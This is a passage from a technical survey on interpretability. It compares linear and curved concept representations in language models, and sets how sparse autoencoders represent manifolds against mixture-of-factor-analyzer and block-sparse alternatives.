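About 70% of the sections are fragile, and outside Gemma only two are globalizable. One tree-local section in Qwen covers 15 charts with almost no error, and 192 of the 512 starting axes led to it. *Semantic Sections* rightly treats this section as weak evidence, because any direction can extend along a chain of charts without contradiction if the chain never closes.

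The main argument against global directions is that the members of a section point in quite different directions. In Gemma's 14 globalizable sections, only 2.6% of the pairs of local directions had a cosine of at least 0.5, and none reached 0.7. In Llama's one globalizable section, the mean cosine was 0.21. Chance would give about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions, so the directions are related but far from identical.

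A fixed direction could produce the same result, because each local direction has to lie in the span of its chart's 32 axes. If a concept had one direction in the full space, the closest match in each chart would be that direction's projection onto the chart's axes, and the projections would be very different for two charts with little in common. The local regression directions on the circle differed for the same reason.

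*Semantic Sections* also reports that sections identify matching directions perfectly, while cosine similarity misses most of them. But the paper defines two directions as matching if they belong to the same section, so the perfect score follows from the definition. An independent test would need concepts with known labels. The paper started from PCA axes instead, and does not say what any of them means. The paper offers a precise way to describe a concept whose direction varies, but does not show that any recognisable concept behaves like this.

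### Does an activation lie in its own tangent space?

Mackey and colleagues asked how much of an activation is linear. They relied on the fact, described earlier, that a sum of concept vectors lies in its own tangent space, while a point on a circle around the origin is perpendicular to its tangent. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear part and leave the curved part as a remainder, called the normal part.

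This requires estimating the tangent space, and the researchers compared two methods. One is local PCA on the 128 nearest activations in a collection of text. The other uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the activation. They took the directions in which the embeddings of the current token and the 15 tokens before it differ from their neighbours in the input embedding table, then used the Jacobian to map these to directions at a later layer.

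They validated the method on a small network with 16-dimensional activations that had to add two numbers modulo 53 and reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of which were non-zero. Networks usually solve modular addition by placing numbers on circles, and this one used two circles, which occupied four dimensions. The list occupied eight dimensions and had the linear structure of a sparse dictionary.

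The projection separated the tasks almost perfectly when it used tangent spaces from the Jacobian. With only the tangent part, the network still reproduced the list but added no better than chance. With only the normal part, it added perfectly but reproduced the list poorly. This is strong evidence that the test can separate the two kinds of structure when the activations are simple enough.

Local PCA separated them less cleanly. Its neighbours included activations with different active entries in the list, so it mixed several flat pieces, as it would near the corner where a floor meets a wall. The Jacobian avoids this problem because it describes small changes to a single input. But it describes changes that the network would allow, some of which may never occur in real text. It can also miss structure that appears only in the middle layers, such as a ring of weekdays, because it starts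 from neighbours in the input table.

The small network was an easy case because its structures fitted into separate dimensions and its circles were nearly perfect. On an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, up to 36% of a point's squared length lies along the tangent, so the projection would count part of a curved concept as linear. Mackey and colleagues found only small errors of this kind in tests on helices.

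### Linear and curved content in larger models

Mackey and colleagues then applied the test to Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Nobody knows the true structure of these models, so they used a readout tool called the J-lens to measure how much recognisable content remained in each part. The J-lens multiplies an activation by an average Jacobian to estimate its effect on the final layer, then ranks the tokens that this effect promotes.

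Six sets of prompts tested for tokens that the model should have in mind without having written them. For example, the rhyme for the next line of a poem should rank highly before the model reaches it, and so should the correct spelling of a mistyped word. With tangent spaces from the Jacobian, the expected token was among the top ten in these shares of cases:

| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
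|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 55% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 57% | 21% |

In Qwen and Llama, most of the readable content is in the tangent part. The tangent spaces have only about 8–17% as many dimensions as the full space, so a random subspace of the same size would be unlikely to hold as much of that content. In Qwen, removing the normal part improved the readout, as if that part were mostly noise.

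Arithmetic was the clearest exception. One set of prompts tested for intermediate results, such as the 7 in (3 + 4) × 2. In OLMo, the median rank of the right token (lower is better) was 7 for the whole activation, 26 for the tangent part and 3 for the normal part. In Llama, the rank worsened from 7 to 17 with the tangent part alone and to 16 with the normal part alone, so both parts seem to matter. This fits the earlier finding that language models place some numbers and dates on circles. In Qwen, the rank improved from 35 to 6 with the tangent part alone. On questions that need two factual steps, the tangent part did better than the whole activation in Qwen but worse in the other two models.

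The results for OLMo are hard to interpret because the local PCA and Jacobian estimates of its tangent space overlap very little. They scored about 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than random subspaces and 1 means that one space contains the other. The local PCA estimate contained about 98% of the activation's squared length, so projecting onto it removed almost nothing. Mackey and colleagues suspect that the Jacobian estimate is poor for this model.

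The J-lens readout also favours linear content because, at a given layer, it applies the same matrix to every activation and so works best for concepts with fixed directions. A network could use information from the normal part in ways this matrix does not detect. The finding is therefore that most of the content a linear tool can read is in the tangent part, not that most of the model's information is linear.

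A large tangent part does not imply a finite dictionary either. Consider the surface of an ice-cream cone with its tip at the origin. Every point is on a straight line from the tip, so the vector to each point lies in the tangent plane there, and the test would classify the whole surface as linear. But these lines point in infinitely many directions, so a finite dictionary cannot have an entry for each one. The test would also classify a ring of weekdays as linear if the strength of the concept varied.

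### Local variation against linearity

The evidence for linear content is compatible with the evidence for local variation. The tangent test estimates a separate tangent space for each activation and checks only whether that space contains the activation, so the result does not depend on whether different activations have similar tangent spaces. In the earlier example with ten active atoms out of 200, every point would pass the test perfectly, although most pairs of points have perpendicular tangent spaces.

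The evidence favors local variation. The displacement study uses neither nearest neighbors nor local PCA, so the usual errors of those methods can't explain its results, and noise in one model would not predict displacements in another. The atlas scores and token-embedding tests also support local variation but have more alternative explanations. The axis claim is very unlikely to hold for language models, given these results and the earlier finding that cluster axes reconstruct activations better than an equal number of global axes.

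The support for linearity is weaker. It comes from three models with at most 7 billion parameters, one readout tool and tangent spaces that are difficult to check, and it varies by task. The claim that a concept has a fixed direction may therefore hold well for some concepts and fail for others, and numbers are among the more likely exceptions. Even when a concept has a fixed direction, adding one average vector may reproduce only about half the effect of a change of context on a particular word.

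None of these studies compared its measurements with what a single sparse dictionary would produce, though researchers could do this with existing tools. A trained SAE rebuilds each activation from one list of atoms, so its reconstructions satisfy the atom claim by design, and they keep the real pattern of which features occur together. Running the atlas procedure on these reconstructions would give a fair baseline. If the reconstructions also had a shearing score of about 0.20, the score for real activations would not be evidence against a global dictionary. If their score were much lower, the mismatch between charts would have to come from the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The same comparison would work for contextual displacements, using the reconstructions of each word's activations in both prompts.

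## How a sparse autoencoder represents a curved set

An SAE rebuilds every activation from one list of atoms, but it can represent a ring of weekdays with those atoms in several ways. *Representation Learning* (2012), a survey of methods that learn features from data, describes a dictionary as a list of directions, with a sparse code picking a different subset to model the tangent space at each point. Whether the dictionary helps a person depends on how many atoms it uses for a curved set and whether the same ones stay active across it.

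### The objective and the data

The SAE objective given earlier, ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z), rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but not keeping the atoms for one concept together. Every atom has length 1, and the encoder ends in a ReLU, so no coefficient can be negative.

Bhalla and colleagues assume that the data follow an additive mixture of manifolds, in which each activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds.

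A manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways of moving along it. Its span, k, is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has d = 1 and k = 2, while a helix has d = 1 and k = 3.

A sparse autoencoder can represent many combinations with few atoms because it adds atoms together. If seven atoms cover the weekdays and 100 cover the colours, 107 atoms cover all 700 combinations. A method that stored typical whole activations as landmarks would need 700 landmarks, one for each combination.

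### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- Capture: a fixed group of at most k atoms rebuilds every point. The same atoms are available everywhere, and only their coefficients change.
- Tiling: each atom covers one patch, and another takes over in the next patch. Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" more broadly and call this clean form "shattering".
- Dilution: several atoms are active at each point, and neighbouring points share some of them. The whole manifold uses far more than k atoms, with a lot of redundancy.

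On a circle, two atoms achieve capture if coefficients can have either sign, and three do the same job if they can't be negative.

Under capture, a group of atoms can represent a small move along the curve because the tangent lies in the group's span. Under tiling with only one active atom per patch, the reconstruction within a patch can only get longer or shorter, while the circle runs at right angles to that direction. With 100 atoms, such an SAE would explain 99.97% of the variance on the circle but almost none of the movement within a patch, so an SAE can score high globally and still fail to describe local variation.

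### When capture is certain

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a manifold under these conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions.
2. The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly that space.
3. The absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1).
4. The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.
5. An ideal encoder computes the codes. The proof uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained.

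The k atoms alone then reconstruct every point with an error of at most a constant times λ. The constant grows as the largest cosine approaches its limit.

The second condition assumes that training has found the right atoms, which is much of what one would like to prove. The theorem adds that a good encoder will use them. For a circle, the third condition requires the lines through any two atoms to be at least 70.5 degrees apart. This excludes tilings, in which neighbouring atoms are similar, and opposite pairs such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are a natural choice when coefficients can't be negative.

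The third condition is also hard for large dictionaries to meet. By the lower bound on overlaps given earlier, 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.0146, which limits the theorem to k ≤ 34. If the concepts active in one activation together span 64 dimensions, the theorem would cover them only if all cosines were below 0.008, which is impossible with this many atoms. For 1,024 atoms in AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, the limit is k = 4. Capture may still happen beyond these limits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

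### How many atoms tiling needs

Suppose N atoms point at evenly spaced positions on a unit circle and only one may be active. The point with the largest error lies halfway between two adjacent atoms, at an angle of π/N from each. The best coefficient leaves an error of sin(π/N) there, which is 0.31 for N = 10 and 0.03 for N = 100.

Mixing the two nearest atoms, with weights that add up to 1, gives a much smaller error than using one atom. The reconstruction lies on the straight line between them, and the worst error is 1 − cos(π/N), or 0.049 for N = 10 and 0.0005 for N = 100. Using ten times as many atoms reduces this error a hundredfold, compared with tenfold when only one atom is active.

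In higher dimensions, linear interpolation inside each patch requires far fewer patches than using one atom per patch. Covering a d-dimensional set with patches of width δ takes on the order of δ^(−d) patches. With one atom per patch, the error is proportional to δ, so an error of ε requires on the order of ε^(−d) atoms. With linear interpolation, the error is proportional to δ², so patches can be √ε wide and their number grows like ε^(−d/2). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ε^(−d) is 10 billion and ε^(−d/2) is 100,000.

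The formal basis for the second rate is local coordinate coding, which describes each point as a combination of nearby anchor points. *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (Yu, Zhang and Gong, 2009) introduced the method. A fuller version, *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (Yu and Zhang, 2009), proves that 1 + d anchors per patch are enough to keep the error within a constant times δ² on a smoothly curved manifold. One anchor is for the centre of the patch and the other d are for the tangent directions, so the example with 100,000 patches would need 1.1 million anchors. The number of anchors depends on the manifold's own dimension, not on how many coordinates the vectors have.

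These growth rates omit constants that can matter more than anything else. In ten dimensions, halving the width of the patches multiplies their number by 1,024.

Two ten-dimensional sets show how much the shape matters:

| Set | Atoms for capture, with coefficients of either sign | Atoms for tiling with a worst error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A unit sphere in 11 dimensions | 11 | more than 80 billion, one active |
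| Ten unit circles in perpendicular planes, added together | 20 | about 1,000, ten active |

Each circle in the second row gets 100 atoms, and the ten errors of 0.031 combine to 0.1. So the local dimension of about 10 in the AlphaEarth embeddings does not by itself make a global dictionary impractical. Its practicality would depend partly on whether those ten directions separate into independent factors.

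An SAE has no particular reason to find a local solution, though. Yu and Zhang point out that a code can be sparse without being local, although every local code is sparse. In one test, they placed 128 anchors at random on a rolled-up sheet and used 500 labelled points to fit a linear formula that would predict a function on the sheet from the codes. Ordinary sparse coding gave weight to distant anchors, and the formula failed to capture the function. The formula worked much better with local coordinate coding, which penalises each weight in proportion to the anchor's squared distance from the point. The sparsity penalty in a standard SAE does not depend on this distance.

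### Synthetic manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on data with known structure. They made 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed each manifold in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and every data point was the sum of points on four of the manifolds. The SAEs had 512 atoms, with between 3 and 25 active at a time.

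To measure capture, the researchers chose a few atoms for each manifold, kept only those atoms' coefficients and checked how much of the manifold's contribution the atoms could rebuild. With very few active atoms, the SAE used the same atoms for unrelated manifolds. With somewhat more, compact groups of atoms emerged. With many, redundant atoms fired at each point, diluting the representation of each manifold.

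The sparse autoencoder captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. This is surprisingly few, because most of these manifolds span two or three dimensions, so capturing four of them at once should take about ten. The result supports the existence of a best sparsity level, but the level found here is hard to explain and probably wouldn't carry over to a language model.

### Years and weekdays in Llama

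The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B:

- Standard SAEs penalise the sum of the coefficients.
- JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold below which it stays off.
- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token.
- BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the first part of the list is also usable alone.

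The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

None of the five SAE types captured the manifolds compactly, with a small group of atoms. PCA needed only a few axes to describe each manifold, such as the weekday ring, so a small group of suitable directions existed. But as SAE atoms were added to the reconstruction, the variance explained kept rising until their number was well above the dimension of the manifold's span. This result is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so some individual manifolds may be captured more compactly.

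The atoms mostly responded to limited, overlapping regions. On the weekday ring, different atoms dominated near different days. The boundaries between their regions depended on the type of SAE, so some of a concept's apparent structure comes from the SAE itself. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the boundaries differ. An atom in a standard or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, whereas TopK makes atoms compete and gives each a wedge of directions.

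The years lie on a helix. Most SAEs learned atoms for the decade and atoms for the final digit, which became active every ten years. A final-digit atom responds to years such as 1907, 1917 and 1927, so it does not cover a single patch of the helix. Twenty decade atoms and ten digit atoms could distinguish 200 years, so the code is fairly efficient, and a person can understand it once they have found both groups.

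### Regrouping atoms by when they fire

If the atoms for a manifold are scattered through the dictionary, one might look for them by comparing directions. This often fails, because the atoms that capture a plane can be perpendicular, and so can atoms on distant patches of a ring. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms fire together, using the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if atom i is active and −1 if not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

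p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each atom fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly atoms i and j tend to fire together or separately, after controlling for all the other atoms. If two atoms fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, their coupling should be close to zero.

Capture produces positive couplings within a group, tiling produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The method clusters atoms by the strength of their couplings, whatever the sign, and then checks whether each cluster's codes have low-dimensional structure.

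On the synthetic data, the clusters matched the true manifolds best with about 8 to 16 active atoms. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison with other similarity measures is less informative because it used only three atoms for each of three manifolds. In that test, the Ising couplings worked about as well as the probability that one atom fires given that another does.

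Negative couplings must be hard to estimate for rare atoms. If 64 of 32,768 atoms are active at a time, an average atom fires on 0.2% of tokens, and two unrelated atoms fire together on about four tokens in a million. It takes a lot of text to tell that a pair fires together less often than that. Bhalla and colleagues, who call the method "a workaround, not a solution", also found that atoms involved in several concepts make the groups less distinct.

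### When common manifolds crowd out rare features

Three atoms can reconstruct a circle exactly, but using more lowers the SAE's sparsity penalty. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients and the code uses the two nearest of N evenly spaced atoms, the average sum is tan(π/N)/(π/N). It falls from 1.27 with four atoms to 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examines whether representing a curved set uses up atoms that could have represented rarer features. Its model assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving n atoms to a feature reduces its loss to n^(−β). The SAE divides N atoms among the features to minimise the total loss, Σ pᵢnᵢ^(−β), where feature i has frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ atoms. At the minimum, moving an atom between features does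 not reduce the total loss, so nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

If α is smaller than β, the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because many of the added atoms go to common manifolds. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation with a single common manifold, an SAE with 100 million atoms found just 3 million features.

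Real SAEs may avoid this problem. When the researchers trained small SAEs on hollow spheres, the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 atoms, with β around 0.05 for those of dimension 6 to 8. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction and one for its opposite, which is close to capture. This is probably because a ReLU encoder switches atoms on at a fixed threshold, which can't pick out the same patch at every radius. Activations usually vary in strength, so the second case seems more realistic.

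The researchers also tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked atoms by how often each one fires and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57 in two SAEs. They took this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but the paper's own formula gives the exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither reading is reliable, because atoms may not correspond one-to-one to features.

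The researchers also checked more directly for crowding. Few atoms in the Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100, had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the SAE they examined closely, that neighbour never fired. This is decent evidence against very dense tiling of low-dimensional sets, since even 26 atoms spaced evenly around a circle would have neighbours above that cosine. But thousands of atoms could fit in a higher-dimensional set without being so close together.

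### Dimension, curvature and reconstruction error

If SAEs approximate curved sets piece by piece, reconstruction should be harder where the geometry is more complicated. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested this with 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They described how the error L falls as the number of atoms n grows by

L = A·n^(−s) + B,

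where s is the rate of improvement and B is a floor. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate B, so for the comparison across layers they set it to zero.

Curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in s across the 42 layers of the larger model. Geometry also predicted the rate better than any function of depth did in blocks of layers held out of the fit. But curvature and dimension tend to rise together in these models, and the larger SAEs had different training budgets, so these results don't show which property causes the difficulty.

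To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues made 150 synthetic manifolds with between 4 and 16 dimensions and independently chosen curvature. They trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 atoms, 32 of them active at a time. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly reconstruction improved as the number of atoms grew, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error remaining at 4,096 atoms, curvature explained 51% and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat manifolds almost perfectly.

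This fits the theory of local interpolation well. Solving for the error in terms of the atom count shows that it is proportional to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of atoms and d is the dimension of the set. Dimension therefore determines how fast the error falls as atoms are added, while curvature multiplies the error. The same theory implies that the error on a curved set can approach zero if the dictionary grows without limit. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether their "wall" would persist in that limit. The answer may make little practical difference, because halving the error on a ten-dimensional set takes 32 times as many atoms.

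### Different atoms from each training run

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the atoms of two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the atoms and the encoder directions that detect them both had a cosine of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of 32,768 atoms in Pythia 160M and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's atoms had no match in any of the other eight.

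The overlap shrank when the dictionary had more atoms or when more of them were active at a time, and it grew with longer training. Many unmatched atoms were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses features that another would find.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, using a looser test that compared only the atoms. On average, an atom reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms reappeared in almost every run, while 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. With ten times as much training data, about 8% were still unstable. Standard SAEs with a similar number of active atoms had only 0.3% unstable atoms, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

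Bhalla and colleagues attribute this instability partly to manifolds, because many different sets of atoms can represent the same curved set. A ring is too simple to show the effect. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows matched atoms to differ by about 45 degrees, so any two even tilings of a circle with four or more atoms would match. But if two random sets of 100 atoms were drawn in a ten-dimensional subspace, about 44% of the atoms in each would have no match, although both sets span the same space.

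Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 100 true features, 20 of which shared a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but atoms for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms from different runs occupied similar subspaces. The size of these subspaces weakens that evidence, since their effective dimension was around 60% of the full dimension, and even unrelated subspaces that large overlap heavily.

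The unstable atoms in GPT-2 also don't look much like pieces of rings or helices. They responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing unstable atoms damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Manifolds may well explain some of the differences between runs, but nobody has shown that they explain most of them.

Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of different SAE types gives better support for the manifold account. They found that the SAEs' atoms matched poorly overall, but that their codes for inputs from one manifold arranged the points in very similar ways.

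### Labels and steering

A label based on one atom can be accurate and still mislead. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain account of the work by Bhalla and colleagues, gives the example of temperature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the manifold, and an atom for extreme heat fires at the other. Someone who read these reasonable labels separately would not learn that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale, and might assume that a text has nothing to do with temperature if the cold-weather atom does not fire.

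Steering with one atom is riskier because it can move a point off the curve. Suppose the goal is to move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) on the unit circle. Adding the atom (0, 1) once gives (1, 1), which is halfway to the target in angle but 41% too far from the centre. Adding it twice gives (1, 2), which is still 27 degrees short and more than twice the correct distance from the centre. No multiple of this atom reaches the target, because the first atom, (1, 0), is still present. Removing the first atom while adding the second works, but that requires knowing that they belong to the same group.

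*Curveball Steering* tested straight-line steering on synthetic surfaces with adjustable curvature. The steering worked on gently curved surfaces but failed beyond a certain curvature, and stronger pushes moved points further off the surface. A small push along one atom may therefore have the effect its label describes even when a large push does not.

### Preserved but scattered

An accurate SAE reconstruction preserves the geometry even if it is spread over many atoms, so Bhalla and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs are wrong. They were able to recover the continuous shapes of the weekday and colour manifolds by projecting activations onto the span of three well-chosen atoms for each. Goodfire also considers SAEs useful to people who keep these limits in mind.

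This defence is mostly convincing for reconstruction, where it amounts to the atom claim, but it depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves out 15%, which could include much of the detail of a small manifold. The researchers also chose the three atoms using labelled examples, which are not available for a concept nobody has thought of yet.

When the geometry of a curved set is spread across several atoms, someone who uses the dictionary one entry at a time can miss it almost as easily as if the dictionary had not captured it. The label "cold weather" for one of these atoms is incomplete, and it is wrong to believe that adding the atom will make the weather the model represents colder by any desired amount. These atoms need to be labelled as a group, with each atom's position in the group, but a standard SAE provides neither the grouping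 nor the positions.

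## Dictionaries with local or grouped structure

In some newer methods, the code includes the grouping of atoms and an activation's position within each group. One method divides the embedding space into regions and gives each region its own axes. Another uses a single dictionary for the whole space but arranges its atoms in small groups.

### A mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model activations with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). This older statistical model treats each activation as the result of a random process:

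1. Pick one of K regions, choosing region k with probability πₖ.
2. Start at the region's centre, its centroid μₖ, and move a random amount along each of its R local axes. These axes are the columns of a matrix Wₖ.
3. Add a little independent noise to every coordinate.

An activation from region k is therefore

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where z is a list of R random numbers. Each region is a cloud that extends along its local axes and is thin in all other directions. Rotating the axes within the flat space they span leaves the cloud unchanged, so the space has a meaning but the individual axes need not.

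Training adjusts the centroids, axes, probabilities and noise together to make the observed activations as likely as possible. The method resembles local PCA, except that it learns the neighbourhoods as well as the axes.

To decompose a new activation, the model first computes each region's responsibility for it,

rₖ(x) = πₖpₖ(x) / Σ πⱼpⱼ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the density of region k's cloud at x. If only two regions are plausible, both are equally common, and one cloud is three times as dense at x, their responsibilities are 75% and 25%. The model then estimates the coordinates z within each region by fitting the offset x − μₖ with the local axes, giving less weight to noisy coordinates.

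For example, four regions could each cover a quarter of the unit circle. The right-hand region has its centroid at (0.90, 0) and a vertical local axis. The point at 18 degrees, (0.95, 0.31), belongs almost entirely to this region and is described as "right-hand region, about 0.3 up". The reconstruction, (0.90, 0.30), is close but not exact because the region's straight axis can't follow the circle's curve.

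### Broad and narrow regions

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on activations from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions per model. They gave each region ten local axes and trained each model on 100 million activations.

Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others are broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. As the number of regions grew, more of them became narrow in Gemma, while most stayed broad in Llama even with 32,000 regions.

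The local axes often separate subtopics. Moving an activation towards the "National" centroid promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association". Adding one local axis promotes words about sports leagues, and adding another promotes words about committees.

A single concept often covers several regions. Emotions, for instance, occupy a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions sampled from the models with 8,000 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. An MFA does not group regions into neighbourhoods or provide rules for converting coordinates between them, which chart-and-transport methods try to do.

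Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each decomposition people could interpret, weighting its parts by length. The share was 96% for the MFAs and 29% for public SAEs, but the criteria were very different. An SAE atom counted as interpretable if its existing description matched the context. The local part of an MFA counted if the activation and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that was weak or absent among the most distant points. An SAE atom with a poor description would therefore fail even if its own nearest examples had a clear theme.

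### Finding and changing concepts

The localization tests check whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable, such as a city's continent. If the method has found the right part, replacing it should change the model's answer accordingly. The RAVEL tests cover continent, language and country, and MCQA covers the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A supervised procedure selects the useful components from each method's decomposition.

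| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
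| Llama, MCQA | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks. It also beat a second supervised method, Desiderata-Based Masking, on five. But these MFAs were smaller than the ones described above, with 25 to 250 regions, and they learned from the benchmark's own training prompts, whereas the SAEs were general-purpose. The table also reports only each method's score at its best layer, and in layers 6 to 12 of Gemma the SAE was better at finding the country.

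On RAVEL, a single factor analyzer, with one set of axes for the whole space, scored the same as the MFA, so those results are not evidence that local structure helps. On MCQA, the single analyzer reached only about 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as support for locality. However, they gave it only as many axes as one region of the MFA, at most 50. PCA also uses one global set of axes, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3%, so the single analyzer may have had too few axes.

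For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ.

This removes some of the old content as it adds the new, which adding an atom does not do, but a partial move can still end up outside a curved set.

A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for its match to the concept and for fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings. The median score for steering with centroids was roughly double that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Using more regions did not consistently improve the score. Simple prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, scored higher than both centroids and SAEs.

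The advantage looks smaller in a preliminary test on 100 features at layer 18 of Gemma, where centroids had a mean score of 0.24 and SAE atoms 0.195, both low on a scale that goes up to 2. In the main Gemma tests, centroids also produced less fluent text, with fluency scores of 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the SAEs.

Reconstruction results were mixed. SAEs usually had a lower error, but the MFA with 32,000 regions did slightly better at layer 18 of Gemma (4.48 against 4.60). At layer 8 of Llama, every MFA had a much lower error than the SAE. Cluster centres with no local axes did too, which suggests a problem with the SAE or its scaling at that layer. Shafran and colleagues also warn that an MFA can fail badly on activations unlike its training data, because it has to use the nearest region even if none fits.

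### A local model is also a global dictionary

Shafran and colleagues present the MFA as an alternative to global directions, but their own equations also turn it into one global dictionary. Put all the centroids and local axes side by side in a single matrix:

A = [μ₁ | W₁ | μ₂ | W₂ | … | μ_K | W_K].

Then x ≈ Ab(x), where the code b(x) lists each region's responsibility followed by its local coordinates multiplied by that responsibility. The matrix A is the same for every activation. Aldroubi and colleagues used the same construction, without centroids, to turn many subspaces into one list of atoms.

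The matrix has K(1 + R) columns. With K = 32,000 regions and R = 10 axes each, that is 32,000 × 11 = 352,000 columns, about 2.7 times the 131,000 atoms in the Llama SAEs used for comparison.

The differences between this model and an SAE are therefore which atoms can be active together, whether regions share atoms, and how many atoms the dictionary contains. Asking whether the model is local or global misses these differences.

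The MFA tightly restricts which atoms may be active together. If one region has all the responsibility, its centroid has coefficient 1, its ten axes may have any coefficients, and all other coefficients are zero. There are 32,000 possible supports, so naming one takes about 15 bits. An SAE with the same 352,000 columns and any 11 active would have about 10⁵³ possible supports, and naming one would take 177 bits. The restriction makes the MFA's code easier to read, because each local axis always appears with the same centroid and the same nine other axes.

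The drawback is that regions cannot share atoms. In the example with four regions on a circle, A has eight columns, but they all lie along two lines, one horizontal and one vertical. Two shared atoms would rebuild the circle exactly, while the eight columns only approximate it. However, the local version gives each region an axis that points roughly further round the circle or directly back, which the shared atoms do not provide.

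Whether language models waste columns in this way is unknown. Shafran and colleagues found examples in which adding a local axis to an activation outside its region still promoted the same subtopic. This suggests that some local axes keep their meaning elsewhere, so regions might be able to share them. Counting near-duplicates among the 320,000 local axes would be a good test. A much shorter global list would be enough if most axes recurred in many regions, but if few did, describing the space with one dictionary would require a very long list.

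### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) allows sharing but restricts how atoms combine. *Structuring Sparsity* divides the dictionary into blocks of b atoms each and writes an activation as

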